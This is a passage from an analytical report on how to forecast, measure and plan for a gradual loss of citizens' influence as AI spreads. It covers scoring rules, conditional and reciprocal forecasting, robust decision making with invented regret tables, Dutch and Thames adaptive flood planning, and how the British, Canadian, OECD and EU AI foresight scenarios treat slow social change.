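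The conditional question about Britain could have what the forecasting guide *Best practices* calls a spurious resolution, one that satisfies the question's wording but not its intention. The guide's example is a question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab, which resolves "yes" because the United States takes over Ford to make cars and Ford happens to research self-driving. Norway already gets more than 25% of its tax revenue from companies because of oil and gas. A British windfall tax on energy companies or banks could similarly meet the condition, so the criteria should exclude such taxes.

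The question about withdrawn policies comes closest to measuring influence, and repeating it every few years could show whether withdrawals are becoming rarer. But ministers who fear voters avoid unpopular policies, so a low number of withdrawals might mean that citizens are powerful. Ministers could also withdraw trivial policies to raise the number.

### The Brier score

Forecasters usually score answers with the Brier score:

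Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 20% chance that the share falls below 45% scores 0.04 (0.2²) if it stays above and 0.64 (0.8²) if it falls below. Little judged political scientists by the same squared error, averaged over many questions.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 20% can expect an average score of 0.16 by reporting 20%, but 0.20 by reporting 40%. The score is less suited to rare disasters. If the disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for someone who gave it 10%. Under a logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened, the penalty for the 1% forecast is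 4.6, twice the 2.3 for the 10% forecast.

### A billion users and other thresholds

When the Centre for Future Generations chose drivers for its scenarios, it also set precise thresholds for the factors it left out. For example, it defined quick uptake as more than a billion people using AI systems every week. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That figure may count some people twice, but other companies also have hundreds of millions of users, so the world has almost certainly passed the threshold.

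The threshold measures uptake well, which is all the Centre meant it to do, but it would be a poor indicator of disempowerment because it doesn't measure whether people have gained or lost influence. For example, someone who uses AI to appeal against a benefits decision and the official who uses it to reject the appeal each count as one user.

The Centre's threshold for job loss is a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment "compared to the baseline due to AI". Nobody can observe that baseline, so if unemployment rose from 4% to 9% during a recession, economists would disagree about how much of the rise was due to AI. Official unemployment also counts only people looking for work. In the tax-base example, every citizen receives an income from the state, so many people who lost their jobs might stop looking. Unemployment could then stay flat while AI took over most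 office work. The share of working-age adults with a job would measure displacement better, but it wouldn't measure influence either.

The Centre defines a public backlash as over 70% of people in the United States, Europe and China wanting AI development stopped altogether. Polls could settle this fairly well outside China. This threshold only measures opinion, but an analyst could add a question about what governments do next. If 70% of a country's voters wanted AI development stopped and the government did nothing for five years, that would be some evidence that voters had little influence, though weak evidence unless the same government used to act on majorities of that size.

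An analyst can test an indicator by comparing how likely it would be if citizens were losing influence with how likely it would be if they were not. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that citizens are losing influence, or odds of 1 to 9. An indicator that is twice as likely if they are would double the odds. Three independent indicators of this kind would raise the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If all three moved because of the same recession, they would count as roughly one, and the probability would be only 18%. A billion weekly users seems about equally likely in either case, so it would not change the odds, and neither would adding more indicators like it.

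People also disagree about which indicators would change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found that people worried about AI disasters and people sceptical of them would learn most from fairly different questions. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A cluster of questions written by one side may therefore fail to persuade the other, whatever the answers are.

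### Scoring a forecast for 2050

The obvious way to score a distant forecast is to wait for the outcome, as Tetlock did with questions he had put to small groups of forecasters in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers better than other forecasters did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 (lower is better). The specialists also beat a rule that always predicted the actual rate of change. Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists at predicting changes to borders (0.097 and 0.092).

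The study shows that some 25-year forecasts can be better than guesswork, but Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose easy questions and had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Their "slow-motion variables" were slow only in that they rarely changed. Changes such as a nuclear test or the recognition of a new border still happen on a specific date. Forecasters who can judge how likely such events are may not be able to judge a loss of influence that has no date.

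A government that has to write its tax law now can't wait years to find out whether a forecast was right. Forecasters have three ways to get feedback sooner.

The first is to look for short-term waypoints. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI or its risks, about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it happened or didn't.

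A question's value of information is the average amount its answer would change the forecast. In an invented example, a forecaster gives the tax-base end-state a 20% chance. A waypoint with a 30% chance of happening would move the forecast to 34% if it happened and 14% if it didn't, an average shift of 8.4 points. A second waypoint would raise the forecast to 90% if it happened, but it has only a 1% chance of happening, so its average shift is 1.4 points. The question about the first waypoint is therefore more valuable, even though the first waypoint is less dramatic.

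Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The result is encouraging, but the popular questions were not meant as indicators of extinction, and forecasters spent at most a minute on each judgement. The measure also depends on forecasters' predictions of how much the answers would change their minds. Until the questions resolve, nobody can check whether they change their minds by that much, or whether they should.

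One of the best waypoints is about disempowerment. It resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems do at least one of five things, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a democracy's national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months. McCaslin and colleagues estimated that knowing the answer would remove about 3.6% of the uncertainty about extinction. It is also one of the few live questions close to this subject, and the forecasting platform Metaculus hosts it in a series of ten questions that stays open until July 2100. But citizens in the tax-base example can still vote, travel and use their bank accounts, so a question like this would resolve "no" even as they lost control of the state.

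In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman of RAND and Metaculus recently built waypoints into a planning method. They break scenarios into drivers and observable signals, choose questions by their value of information, and revise the scenarios when a question resolves unexpectedly.

### Conditional pairs

Another approach is to ask for two forecasts of the same outcome, one assuming that a condition holds and one assuming that it doesn't. The Metaculus series includes four such pairs, each linking a waypoint to extinction. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because they can show decision-makers how an outcome depends on their choices.

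Only one forecast in each pair ever gets a score, because the condition either holds or doesn't. If company taxes have a 5% chance of supplying a quarter of British tax revenue, forecasters have little reason to work hard on the forecast that assumes they will.

The difference between the two forecasts also doesn't measure the condition's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still be sure that masks save lives. Similarly, parliament is most likely to raise taxes on AI companies after wages have collapsed, and the collapse might damage democracy whatever parliament did.

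Karger and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. That question is about the policy's effects, which a finance minister needs to know. But nobody will ever observe the answer, because the government can't both adopt the policy and not adopt it.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring can reward effort on questions like that one. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two separate teams, and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully and get it roughly right should do the same, because their best guess about the truth is then also their best guess about the other team's median.

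Everyone could collect the same prize by answering zero. Karger and colleagues argue that this is a bad strategy once people know that at least one participant will do the work honestly. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organiser has to keep the teams anonymous.

In a test of the idea, 1,284 people forecast quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on what happened, a second for prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third for prizes drawn at random. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups were statistically indistinguishable and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the second group did worse than the first by a small but statistically significant margin.

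*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that these participants were predicting an expert panel, whereas in reciprocal scoring the two teams predict each other. The experiment therefore tested a related method. Karger and colleagues did use two real teams, each with a dozen skilled forecasters, to estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' answers converged, which shows that the method is workable, but there was no true answer against which to check their accuracy.

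Reciprocal scoring is least reliable when both teams share a mistaken belief. If everybody assumes that elections are enough to keep a state responsive, a forecaster with good reasons to doubt it loses money by saying so. Larger teams don't fix this if no member thinks to question the assumption, but they do help with missing facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

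The method may be more useful for choosing waypoints than for estimating the chance of disempowerment itself. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using it to judge how informative a question would be, as well as to judge forecasts.

### Changes that no indicator captures

A critic might object that the most important changes are those that no indicator captures. People can measure votes, taxes and strikes, but not whether a parliament still believes it could refuse a powerful company. The slow failure Christiano describes begins with this gap between what people can measure and what they want. A ministry that watches a dozen indicators could become more confident while missing the change.

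The working notes in *Conditional Trees* list what each expert said beside the resulting question, and the comparison supports the critic. The expert behind the disempowerment question imagined people losing control of their own lives in some area of administration, followed by an inadequate response. The final question omits the response, which would show whether citizens could still get a mistake corrected. Another expert described friendships, democracy and trust in institutions all declining together, but the team never completed the question based on that description.

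A third expert worried that AI would wreck social institutions while people didn't seem to care. The forecasting question based on this worry has two parts. The first requires an AI system that can, among other things, explore the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second requires any one of five signs of social decline, such as a net two million people passing from democratic to autocratic rule. A coup in one small country could satisfy the second part, even if AI had nothing to do with it.

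Still, readers can see the loss here because McCaslin and colleagues published both versions. If the worry had never been written down, critics would have nothing to compare. Question writers can also recover some of what they leave out by basing the answer on people's judgement. For example, a question could ask what average rating political scientists will give American democracy in Bright Line Watch's 2035 survey. The ratings can reflect things that no statistic covers, although raters' standards can drift.

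Influence is also easier to observe when people try to use it. One question could be whether the government will make concessions if public-sector unions hold a national strike against automation. This would detect a loss of power that doesn't show up in tax data, but only if there is a strike. People may stop striking because they are content or because they have given up, so the cluster also needs a question about how often people strike and a survey of those who don't about their reasons.

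## Choosing policies when probabilities are unknown

A government may learn from forecasting questions that citizens are losing influence, but it needs another way to choose a response. Robust decision making is a way to compare policies before people agree on the probabilities. Its users look for a policy that does reasonably well in many futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

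### Searching for the futures where a policy fails

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out the method for decisions whose effects last for decades. The analyst begins with four lists:

- actions that the government could take now
- uncertainties that it can't control
- relationships that link the actions and uncertainties to results, usually written as a computer model
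- measures of success, including those that rival groups would choose

A computer then runs each policy through hundreds or even millions of futures. The analyst looks for the conditions in which a promising policy does badly, changes the policy to cope with them, and searches again.

Lempert and colleagues call the model a "scenario generator" and say that even a look-up table could do the job. The model supplies a wide range of futures to test policies against and doesn't have to predict what will happen, so they would rather include a few impossible futures than miss one that matters. If an implausible future turns out to decide the result, the analyst can examine it and remove it then. Morphological analysis instead discards doubtful combinations before anyone has tested a policy on them.

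They demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. No fixed policy proved robust, but an adaptive one did. It set environmental goals for the next ten years and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost rose too high. It performed well across a wide range of futures under four different value systems. RAND staff who stood in for interest groups then proposed surprises, and the analysts tested the policy against those too. It still failed in a few futures. The method can't remove such failures, but decision-makers can use it to identify the futures in which their chosen policy would fail.

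### Three policies and four futures

Analysts can compare policies by their regret, which is the gap between a policy's result in one future and the best result that any available policy would achieve in that future:

regret = best available result − this policy's result

Suppose the government in the tax-base example has three options. It can tax AI profits and spend the money each year, tax them and save half the money in a reserve that holds no AI shares, or restrict AI from the start so that people keep most jobs. The table gives invented scores out of 100, first for living standards and then for citizens' influence.

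| Future | Spend | Save | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces little work | 70 / 90 | 66 / 90 | 60 / 90 |
| AI replaces most work, but votes and courts keep citizens powerful | 100 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 60 / 90 |
| AI replaces most work, and citizens' influence depends on the tax base | 100 / 20 | 90 / 50 | 60 / 80 |
| AI replaces most work, then competition wipes out AI profits | 30 / 60 | 50 / 70 | 60 / 80 |

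If living standards and influence count equally, each policy's result is the average of its two scores. In the last future, restricting AI gets 70 and spending gets 45, so spending has a regret of 25.

| Future | Spend | Save | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little work replaced | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Votes and courts hold | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Influence depends on the tax base | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| AI profits disappear | 25 | 10 | 0 |
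| **Largest regret** | 25 | 10 | 20 |

Saving is never the only best policy, but its result is always close to the best. The gap between a policy's result and the best possible result in the same future is called regret, and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Lempert and colleagues borrow from this rule but list several faults in it. One very unlikely future can decide the result, participants can sway it by lying about their views, and an opinion counts the same whether one person or a million people hold it. They prefer to look for a policy with small regret across many futures, then show in which futures it does badly.

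Different values can also change the choice. Someone who cared only about living standards would choose saving, with a largest regret of 10. Someone who cared only about influence would choose restriction, which has no regret on that measure, while saving has a regret of 30 in the future where influence depends on the tax base. To reduce that regret, a fourth policy could combine the reserve with a rule that keeps people in essential jobs, since the backward analysis suggested that citizens keep some power while the state can't run without them. If this policy scores 64 / 90, 84 / 90, 84 / 76 and 46 / 74 in the four futures, its largest regret is 10 with equal weights, 16 for living standards alone and 6 for influence alone. The worst regret under any of the three views therefore falls from 30 to 16.

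Adding the fourth policy also changes the regret of the others. With equal weights, saving alone had no regret in the third future but now has a regret of 10, although its results have not changed. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore influence the comparison.

Lempert and colleagues use probabilities only late in the analysis, to ask how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. With equal weights, saving does 2 or 5 points worse than spending in the first two futures and 10 or 15 points better in the last two. Saving has the higher average result whenever the last two futures have a combined probability above one third, however that probability is divided between them, so a minister doesn't need to know whether the figure is 40% or 80%. Spending has the higher average result whenever the combined probability is below about 12%.

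### Planning to change course

Most governments can revise a policy later, and planners can prepare for this. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier planning methods to do so. The planner works out each policy's tipping point, the conditions under which the policy would no longer meet its objectives. The policy's "sell-by date" is when those conditions arrive. This date varies between scenarios and only needs to be roughly right. The planner also tracks information called signposts, and a trigger is the value of a signpost that sets off an action agreed beforehand.

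The planner then draws the policies in the style of a metro map. Each line is a policy and ends at that policy's tipping point. Interchange stations show which other policies are still available. The map can show that a cheap first step leads to a dead end, or that a government must act now to keep a later option open.

Haasnoot and colleagues drew such a map for the freshwater supply from the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake. They estimated that the current policy would last about 30 years, and that improvements could add another ten. Raising the lake substantially would work until after 2100 but would not be needed before 2080. The plan therefore proposed planning rules to stop new buildings from obstructing a later rise. They had no fast model of the delta, so they based the dates on expert judgement and earlier studies. Newer model results suggested that the current policy might last about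 50 years, so the first estimate may have been 20 years too short, even though water supply is relatively easy to measure.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are a good precedent because the sea also rises slowly. At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, it rose by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

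The plan uses precise thresholds. According to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), the threshold for raising the defences downstream of the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London, is reached when the water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend. Brand and Haigh report that the barrier can close no more than 50 times a year on average, because engineers need time to maintain it. The later options are to improve the barrier, add flood storage, build a new barrier, or build one with locks.

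In 2023, the Environment Agency completed its first full update of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency moved the deadline for upgrading the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, so that the chosen option could be working by 2070. It now expects planning for the downstream upgrades to take 10 to 15 years instead of five, although their deadline is still 2040.

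These changes show that regular reviews work, but even this plan may be running late. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the *Financial Times* quoted unnamed officials as saying the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They expected it to be closing 50 times a year by 2035. If a replacement still takes 30 years from decision to operation, the government should have decided in 2020 to have one ready by 2050, and should decide by 2030 to have one ready by 2060. Higher defences upstream would let the barrier stay open for more high tides, but the deadline for raising them is 2050.

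### Triggers for AI policy

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reconsidering their AI plans. Their two examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks and AI automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume slow progress. They warn that annual reviews would be too slow if AI became transformative in the late 2020s. Large language models did the primary drafting of the RAND review, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text.

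The 50% trigger needs resolution criteria as careful as those of a forecasting question. AI might do 80% of research tasks, but those tasks might take up only 20% of researchers' time, and it is unclear which figure counts. The AI companies are best placed to measure it, but Sarma and colleagues expect some to be reluctant to share the results. The trigger calls for a review of assumptions. Haasnoot and colleagues allow for such reviews too, but their triggers can also start a particular action, which is harder for a government to put off.

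*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies other parts of this tradition to AI. Capability-based planning means working out what a government must be able to do in a crisis, such as cut off a dangerous AI system. Mengesha and colleagues borrow from robust decision making the idea of choosing varied scenarios without weighting them by likelihood. They then compare decision rules, such as preferring capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious damage, or those that have no substitute. They also adopt the advice from adaptive pathways to revisit the plan at agreed signposts.

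In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive help, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%. If the broader pattern holds in a larger study, a government could start on coordination before settling its attitude to risk. But leaving scenarios unweighted isn't neutral, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, because the choice of scenarios then acts as the weighting. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for emergency planning were about terrorism.

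The pilot is less useful for slow risks. Where possible, the team chose scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms, which non-event risks lack by definition. In one scenario, about winning a race to AGI, none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either the list of capabilities is incomplete or the problem doesn't call for emergency response. The second explanation would probably apply to the tax-base example, which involves no emergency. The paper also specifies which capabilities to hold but not when to invest in them.

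Mengesha and colleagues say that testing capabilities across many futures "has yet to be applied seriously to AI". By that account, no one has done a full robust-decision study of AI's effects on society.

### Can it work without a good model?

Such a study would need a way to estimate how policies affect results. Engineers can calculate how a higher wall changes the risk of flooding in London, but nobody can calculate how a reserve would change citizens' influence in 2050. In the invented scores above, the reserve's effect in the third future, an increase in influence from 20 to 50, is an assumption. Running a million variations of it on a computer would not produce any evidence for it.

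Defenders of the method can reply that it was designed for people who disagree about the model. An analyst could run each policy through several rival models, including one in which influence depends on revenue and one in which votes and courts protect it. A policy that did well in all of them would be a reasonable choice even if nobody knew which model was right.

This reply is persuasive only if one of the models is roughly correct. Lempert and colleagues say their approach is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't diverse enough. If citizens lose influence mainly because AI shapes what they want, the same useless policy could look best in every model based on taxes and strikes.

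Even with invented numbers, the method can show which ones are worth researching. In the comparison of the original three policies, restriction has a largest regret of 20, all of it from lost living standards in the future where votes and courts remain effective. Restriction would rank ahead of saving if that loss were less than half as large. Economists could study how much restricting AI would lower living standards, which is much easier than predicting how democracy will look in 2050.

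### When the trigger comes too late

In the tax-base example, each increase in AI's share of revenue makes it harder for parliament to restrict AI, whereas a rising sea doesn't reduce the Environment Agency's power to build a barrier. Lempert and colleagues describe elections and free speech as ways for a society to find and correct its errors. Gradual disempowerment would weaken both, and could therefore defeat an adaptive plan meant to detect it.

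The small stock-and-flow model of the tax base shows how much timing could matter. Suppose nobody resists AI's growing share of revenue until it passes a trigger, and the government then resists at full strength (k = 1). A trigger set at 50% of revenue is reached in 2050. If the government can act at once, AI's share falls to about a third by 2070 and keeps falling. If the government needs ten years to prepare, the share reaches 100% before it acts, and the restriction lowers the share only briefly. A trigger set at 25% is reached in 2040, early enough to allow for the same ten years of preparation.

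Setting triggers early would help, but early triggers are easier to dismiss as false alarms. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that natural variation can hide changes in extreme floods and droughts for years, and revenue from AI profits could fluctuate just as much. A minister may also welcome a distant trigger as a reason to do nothing now. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive so they can leave hard choices to someone else.

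A better remedy is to make the response automatic. The law could require the government to start paying half of all AI tax revenue into the reserve once AI profits supplied a quarter of total revenue. Lempert and colleagues argue that the best adaptive strategies close off some future options while leaving others open, and cite constitutions that prevent governments from ignoring election results. A later parliament might still repeal the rule, but only openly, and a constitutional rule would be harder to remove than a minister's promise. The rule would also be easiest to pass before pensions depended on the money.

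### Who decides what counts as failure?

A tipping point requires a target, and people disagree about how much influence citizens should have. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers sometimes keep targets vague even in water management. They suggest calculating the result for several precise targets and letting people debate those.

They also drew separate routes through the IJsselmeer map for people who trust government control, people who put fairness and the environment first, and people who trust markets and technology. The later parts of the routes differed, but all three groups could accept using water more efficiently as a first step. In the tax-base example, a reserve might be a first step that people with different outlooks could accept. People who worry about disempowerment would want it so that parliament could afford to restrict AI, while people who don't could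 still want it in case AI profits collapsed.

Agreeing on the first step only postpones the argument, and the definition of failure may weaken in the meantime. A government that revises its plan every ten years could accept slightly less influence each time. It could guard against this by publishing its original definition of failure and continuing to report results against it, even after adopting a new one.

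## How government foresight reports treat gradual social change

Several governments and international bodies published AI scenarios in 2026 to help officials test their plans. These tests can't show whether a plan would cope with a slow loss of human influence unless one of the scenarios includes that loss or officials add it themselves.

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, published *Foresight on AI* in February. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), appeared the same month and describes four courses that AI progress could take. The Government Office for Science released *AI Scenarios 2030* in June. *Futures of EU democracy*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Dujardin, Goran and colleagues (2026), describes four possible versions of European democracy.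 None of these reports assigns probabilities to its scenarios, but they differ on most other points.

| | Horizon | What separates the scenarios | Can society respond? | Loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2030, with short outlooks to 2040 | AI capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation | People protest, but the UK government takes no action | A detail in some scenarios |
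| Canada | None stated; two scenes take place in 2035 | Themes such as relationships, unreliable AI and work | Yes, in a few scenes | The subject of many scenes |
| OECD | 2030 | AI capability | Not one of the drivers | Implied by how much help AI needs from people |
| European Union | 2050 | Which group gains power: citizens, unelected experts or technology companies | Yes, and one scenario depends on it | The main outcome of two scenarios |

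### Human influence as a detail

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its six drivers "do not explicitly focus on societal impacts", and describes those impacts in the scenario narratives instead. In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029 and generally does what its operators intend. People still approve the most important decisions but override the AI less and less, "gradually eroding human influence over decision-making". In the outlook to 2040, people will probably become increasingly disempowered as they delegate more decisions, even if the systems stay secure.

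The prediction for 2040 is close to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on AI rebelling. But it is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph about sudden breakthroughs and security risks. The executive summary mentions that AI pushes people "out of the loop", but presents this as a cause of unemployment. An official who read only the summary could easily miss the slow risk.

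Dependence on AI also appears in the other stories. In Take-Off, people approve recommendations that they struggle to understand. In Augmented Growth, the most hopeful scenario, many workers can't do their jobs without AI and are losing their skills. Even in Slow Burn, where AI progress disappoints, many young people rely on AI companions for friendship and therapy. Because dependence appears in such different futures, policies to limit it might be worth having however capable AI becomes. The key findings also list dependence among the risks that could do significant harm without dramatic progress in AI.

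GO-Science had already named the "wider societal consequences of well intentioned use" as a source of harm in the summary of its 2023 scenarios. This is a structural risk, although GO-Science did not call it one. As in 2026, however, none of the drivers represented people's influence over decisions.

The OECD paper is about what AI can do. Hobbs and colleagues score nine abilities, such as language, creativity and robotics, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Across the paper's four trajectories, people's role shrinks as AI progress gets faster. If progress stalls, people still have to prompt AI in detail and check its work. If progress slows, they define the tasks and review important decisions. If it continues, they set only the general direction and limits. If it accelerates, AI systems pursue broad goals that they can revise themselves.

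On this view, the human role depends on what the machine can't yet do. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, all from computer science or robotics, who pointed out that the role is also a design choice. Two countries could use identical AI but leave people in charge to very different degrees, and both would get the same score on a capability scale.

### A government that never acts

The British scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that policies are easier to test, although GO-Science conceded in 2023 that it was "implausible" to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030. The omission matters little when officials are testing defences against criminals, because the threat comes from outside the government. With a slow structural risk, the government's own response can be part of the cause. The AI tax in the tax-base example is such a response, and scenarios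 that exclude government action can't include it.

The Transformation Economy scenario comes close to covering the political effects of people's labour no longer being needed, but it goes no further than a strained budget. Income tax revenue falls and welfare costs rise, and Britain might struggle to tax profits because they flow largely to foreign companies. The outlook to 2040 suggests that the country may need a new social contract, because people would no longer exchange their labour for resources. That addresses what people would live on, but not the political leverage they get from their labour being needed.

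The assumption also makes the scenario's politics hard to interpret. Large crowds protest against AI, populist parties campaign against it, and it has become the decisive political issue, yet the British government does nothing. In a real country, that might be a sign that voters had lost influence, but here it happens because the exercise excludes intervention. The Government Office for Science recognises that public trust could be one of the most important influences on AI adoption, especially if distrust led governments to intervene, but the exercise leaves out Jedlička's mobilisation loop, in which protest leads to limits on AI.

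Officials could keep the method and add a second round. After testing whether an AI tax fixes the budget, they would assume parliament had passed the tax and ask what the government could no longer afford to do.

### Why short horizons favour shocks

Suppose citizens lose 2% of their remaining influence over the state every year. They would lose about 8% between 2026 and 2030, which is hardly enough to justify a scenario, but 38% by 2050. A cyberattack can happen in full within either period, so a writer with a four-year horizon has much more to say about cyberattacks than about this gradual loss.

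The choice of drivers has a similar effect, because scenarios differ mainly in their drivers. In the British set, people's influence erodes most clearly in the two futures with the highest unemployment. An official therefore can't use the set to examine a country where people lose influence while employment stays high. A separate driver, such as whether people can get an AI-assisted decision reversed, would make that possible.

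The accompanying guidance also focuses on sudden change. The Government Office for Science recommends testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that unexpectedly fails, a trend that unexpectedly stops, and an unforeseen event. None of these describes the danger in the tax-base example, where the tax raises the intended revenue, the trend towards AI continues, and elections take place on schedule. Officials would need to add a fourth case in which everything goes as expected.

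Comparing the two British sets could also hide a slow change, because the ends of each scale mark the most extreme outcomes that seem plausible for 2030. In 2023, the scenario AI Disappoints scored 2 for the use of AI. Its successor, Slow Burn, scores 1 for adoption, although even a 1 now means widespread use. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from roughly 200 million to 800 million. Someone who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that the newer scenario has less use of AI, because the scale itself had changed. Scoring both sets against the same starting year would prevent this.

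Officials have reasons for these choices. The Government Office for Science warns that outcomes become much more uncertain after 2030, and argues that collecting data and calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. It also kept the scenarios broad so that every department could use them. Hobbs and colleagues left out probabilities because their experts had little confidence in predicting the pace of progress. But the performance levels those experts expected matched the two middle trajectories, which gives readers a rough ranking.

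The concern about pace is justified. The OECD's lowest trajectory assumes that AI stays at about its October 2025 level, and AI was already well beyond that by the end of 2026. But fast progress also means that scenarios based on capability go out of date quickly. If nobody can predict capability, officials can assume that AI will become very capable and focus on how institutions would cope. That analysis could extend beyond 2030.

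### Scenes from everyday life

Policy Horizons Canada instead uses comics, short stories and invented documents. In one comic, a woman with good credit has applied for 22 apartments and been rejected instantly each time. Her brother looks after her son when she works nights, and her landlord's software has recorded him as an unknown man. It has also flagged an "unauthorized occupant" after detecting a ball and a doll outside. The software shares its records with other landlords, whose software rejects her for "frequent nightly visitors" and undeclared tenants. The final screen has an "Override" button, but she never finds out what went wrong.

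Unlike a score for adoption, the scene conveys how tenants lose the ability to correct a mistake about themselves, even though each landlord may have an ordinary reason to buy the software and none needs to intend any harm. The loss also has no exact date, only a range between the first camera and the twenty-second rejection.

An official who wanted to test a law giving tenants access to their records would learn much less from the comic. It doesn't show how many landlords use the software, how often it makes mistakes, or whether a landlord who heard the woman's explanation would press the button. Access to the records might solve the problem if most landlords would press it, but would achieve little if they trust the software over the tenant. The scene fits both cases, so officials would have to supply the missing facts themselves.

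The scenes also leave open how well society can respond. The scenario that includes the apartment search, "Algorithms in the shadows", describes a world where it is nearly impossible to establish who is responsible for a decision. But it also contains a letter, dated January 2035, from an insurance company that has settled a class action. The company had used faulty AI and improper personal data to set premiums between 2025 and 2033. It refunds one customer $8,634.74, deletes the data and accepts outside audits. Elsewhere, a manager asks a former employee to return because the AI that replaced her doesn't work. Courts may succeed in some cases and fail in many others, but the scenes don't show which outcome is typical or how the country got there.

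Policy Horizons Canada says it offers no specific policy guidance and presents the scenes as a way to explore changes and question assumptions. The scenes suit that purpose well. A reader of the apartment story would probably think to ask about appeals, while someone reading a capability score might not.

### Slow paths to 2050

The European report combines scenes of everyday life with an account of how society could get there. Dujardin and colleagues chose 2050 to give developments time to unfold without requiring society to change implausibly fast. They collected over a thousand early signs of change, looking for ones that ran against current trends because planning around the trends themselves would only have produced reactive policies. They then selected 62 signs and grouped them into nine issues, such as the growing popularity of unelected experts. More than 80 experts worked out what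 each issue might lead to, and the team combined the recurring consequences into four scenarios.

One scenario, Technocratic Governance Overreach, resembles gradual disempowerment. In the late 2020s, divided parties appoint unelected experts to run parts of the government. The experts' policies work, so during the 2030s people come to care more about results than procedures. By the 2040s, voters see that elections make little difference to who governs, and many stop taking part. By 2050, parliaments and courts can no longer restrain the executive.

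A short story then follows Maria Lopez, a retired union organiser with arthritis. She campaigns against this government even though its healthcare and housing may serve her better than an elected government's would, and she wonders whether that makes her a hypocrite. Kulveit and colleagues would call her situation relative disempowerment, because she has less influence but a better life.

Readers can dispute each step in this path. Italy, for example, has had several governments led by unelected experts, most recently under Mario Draghi from 2021 to 2022, and elected politicians returned to power after the next election. This suggests that appointing experts doesn't by itself start the slide. But these governments were short-lived, and the scenario requires expert rule to last long enough for people to get used to it.

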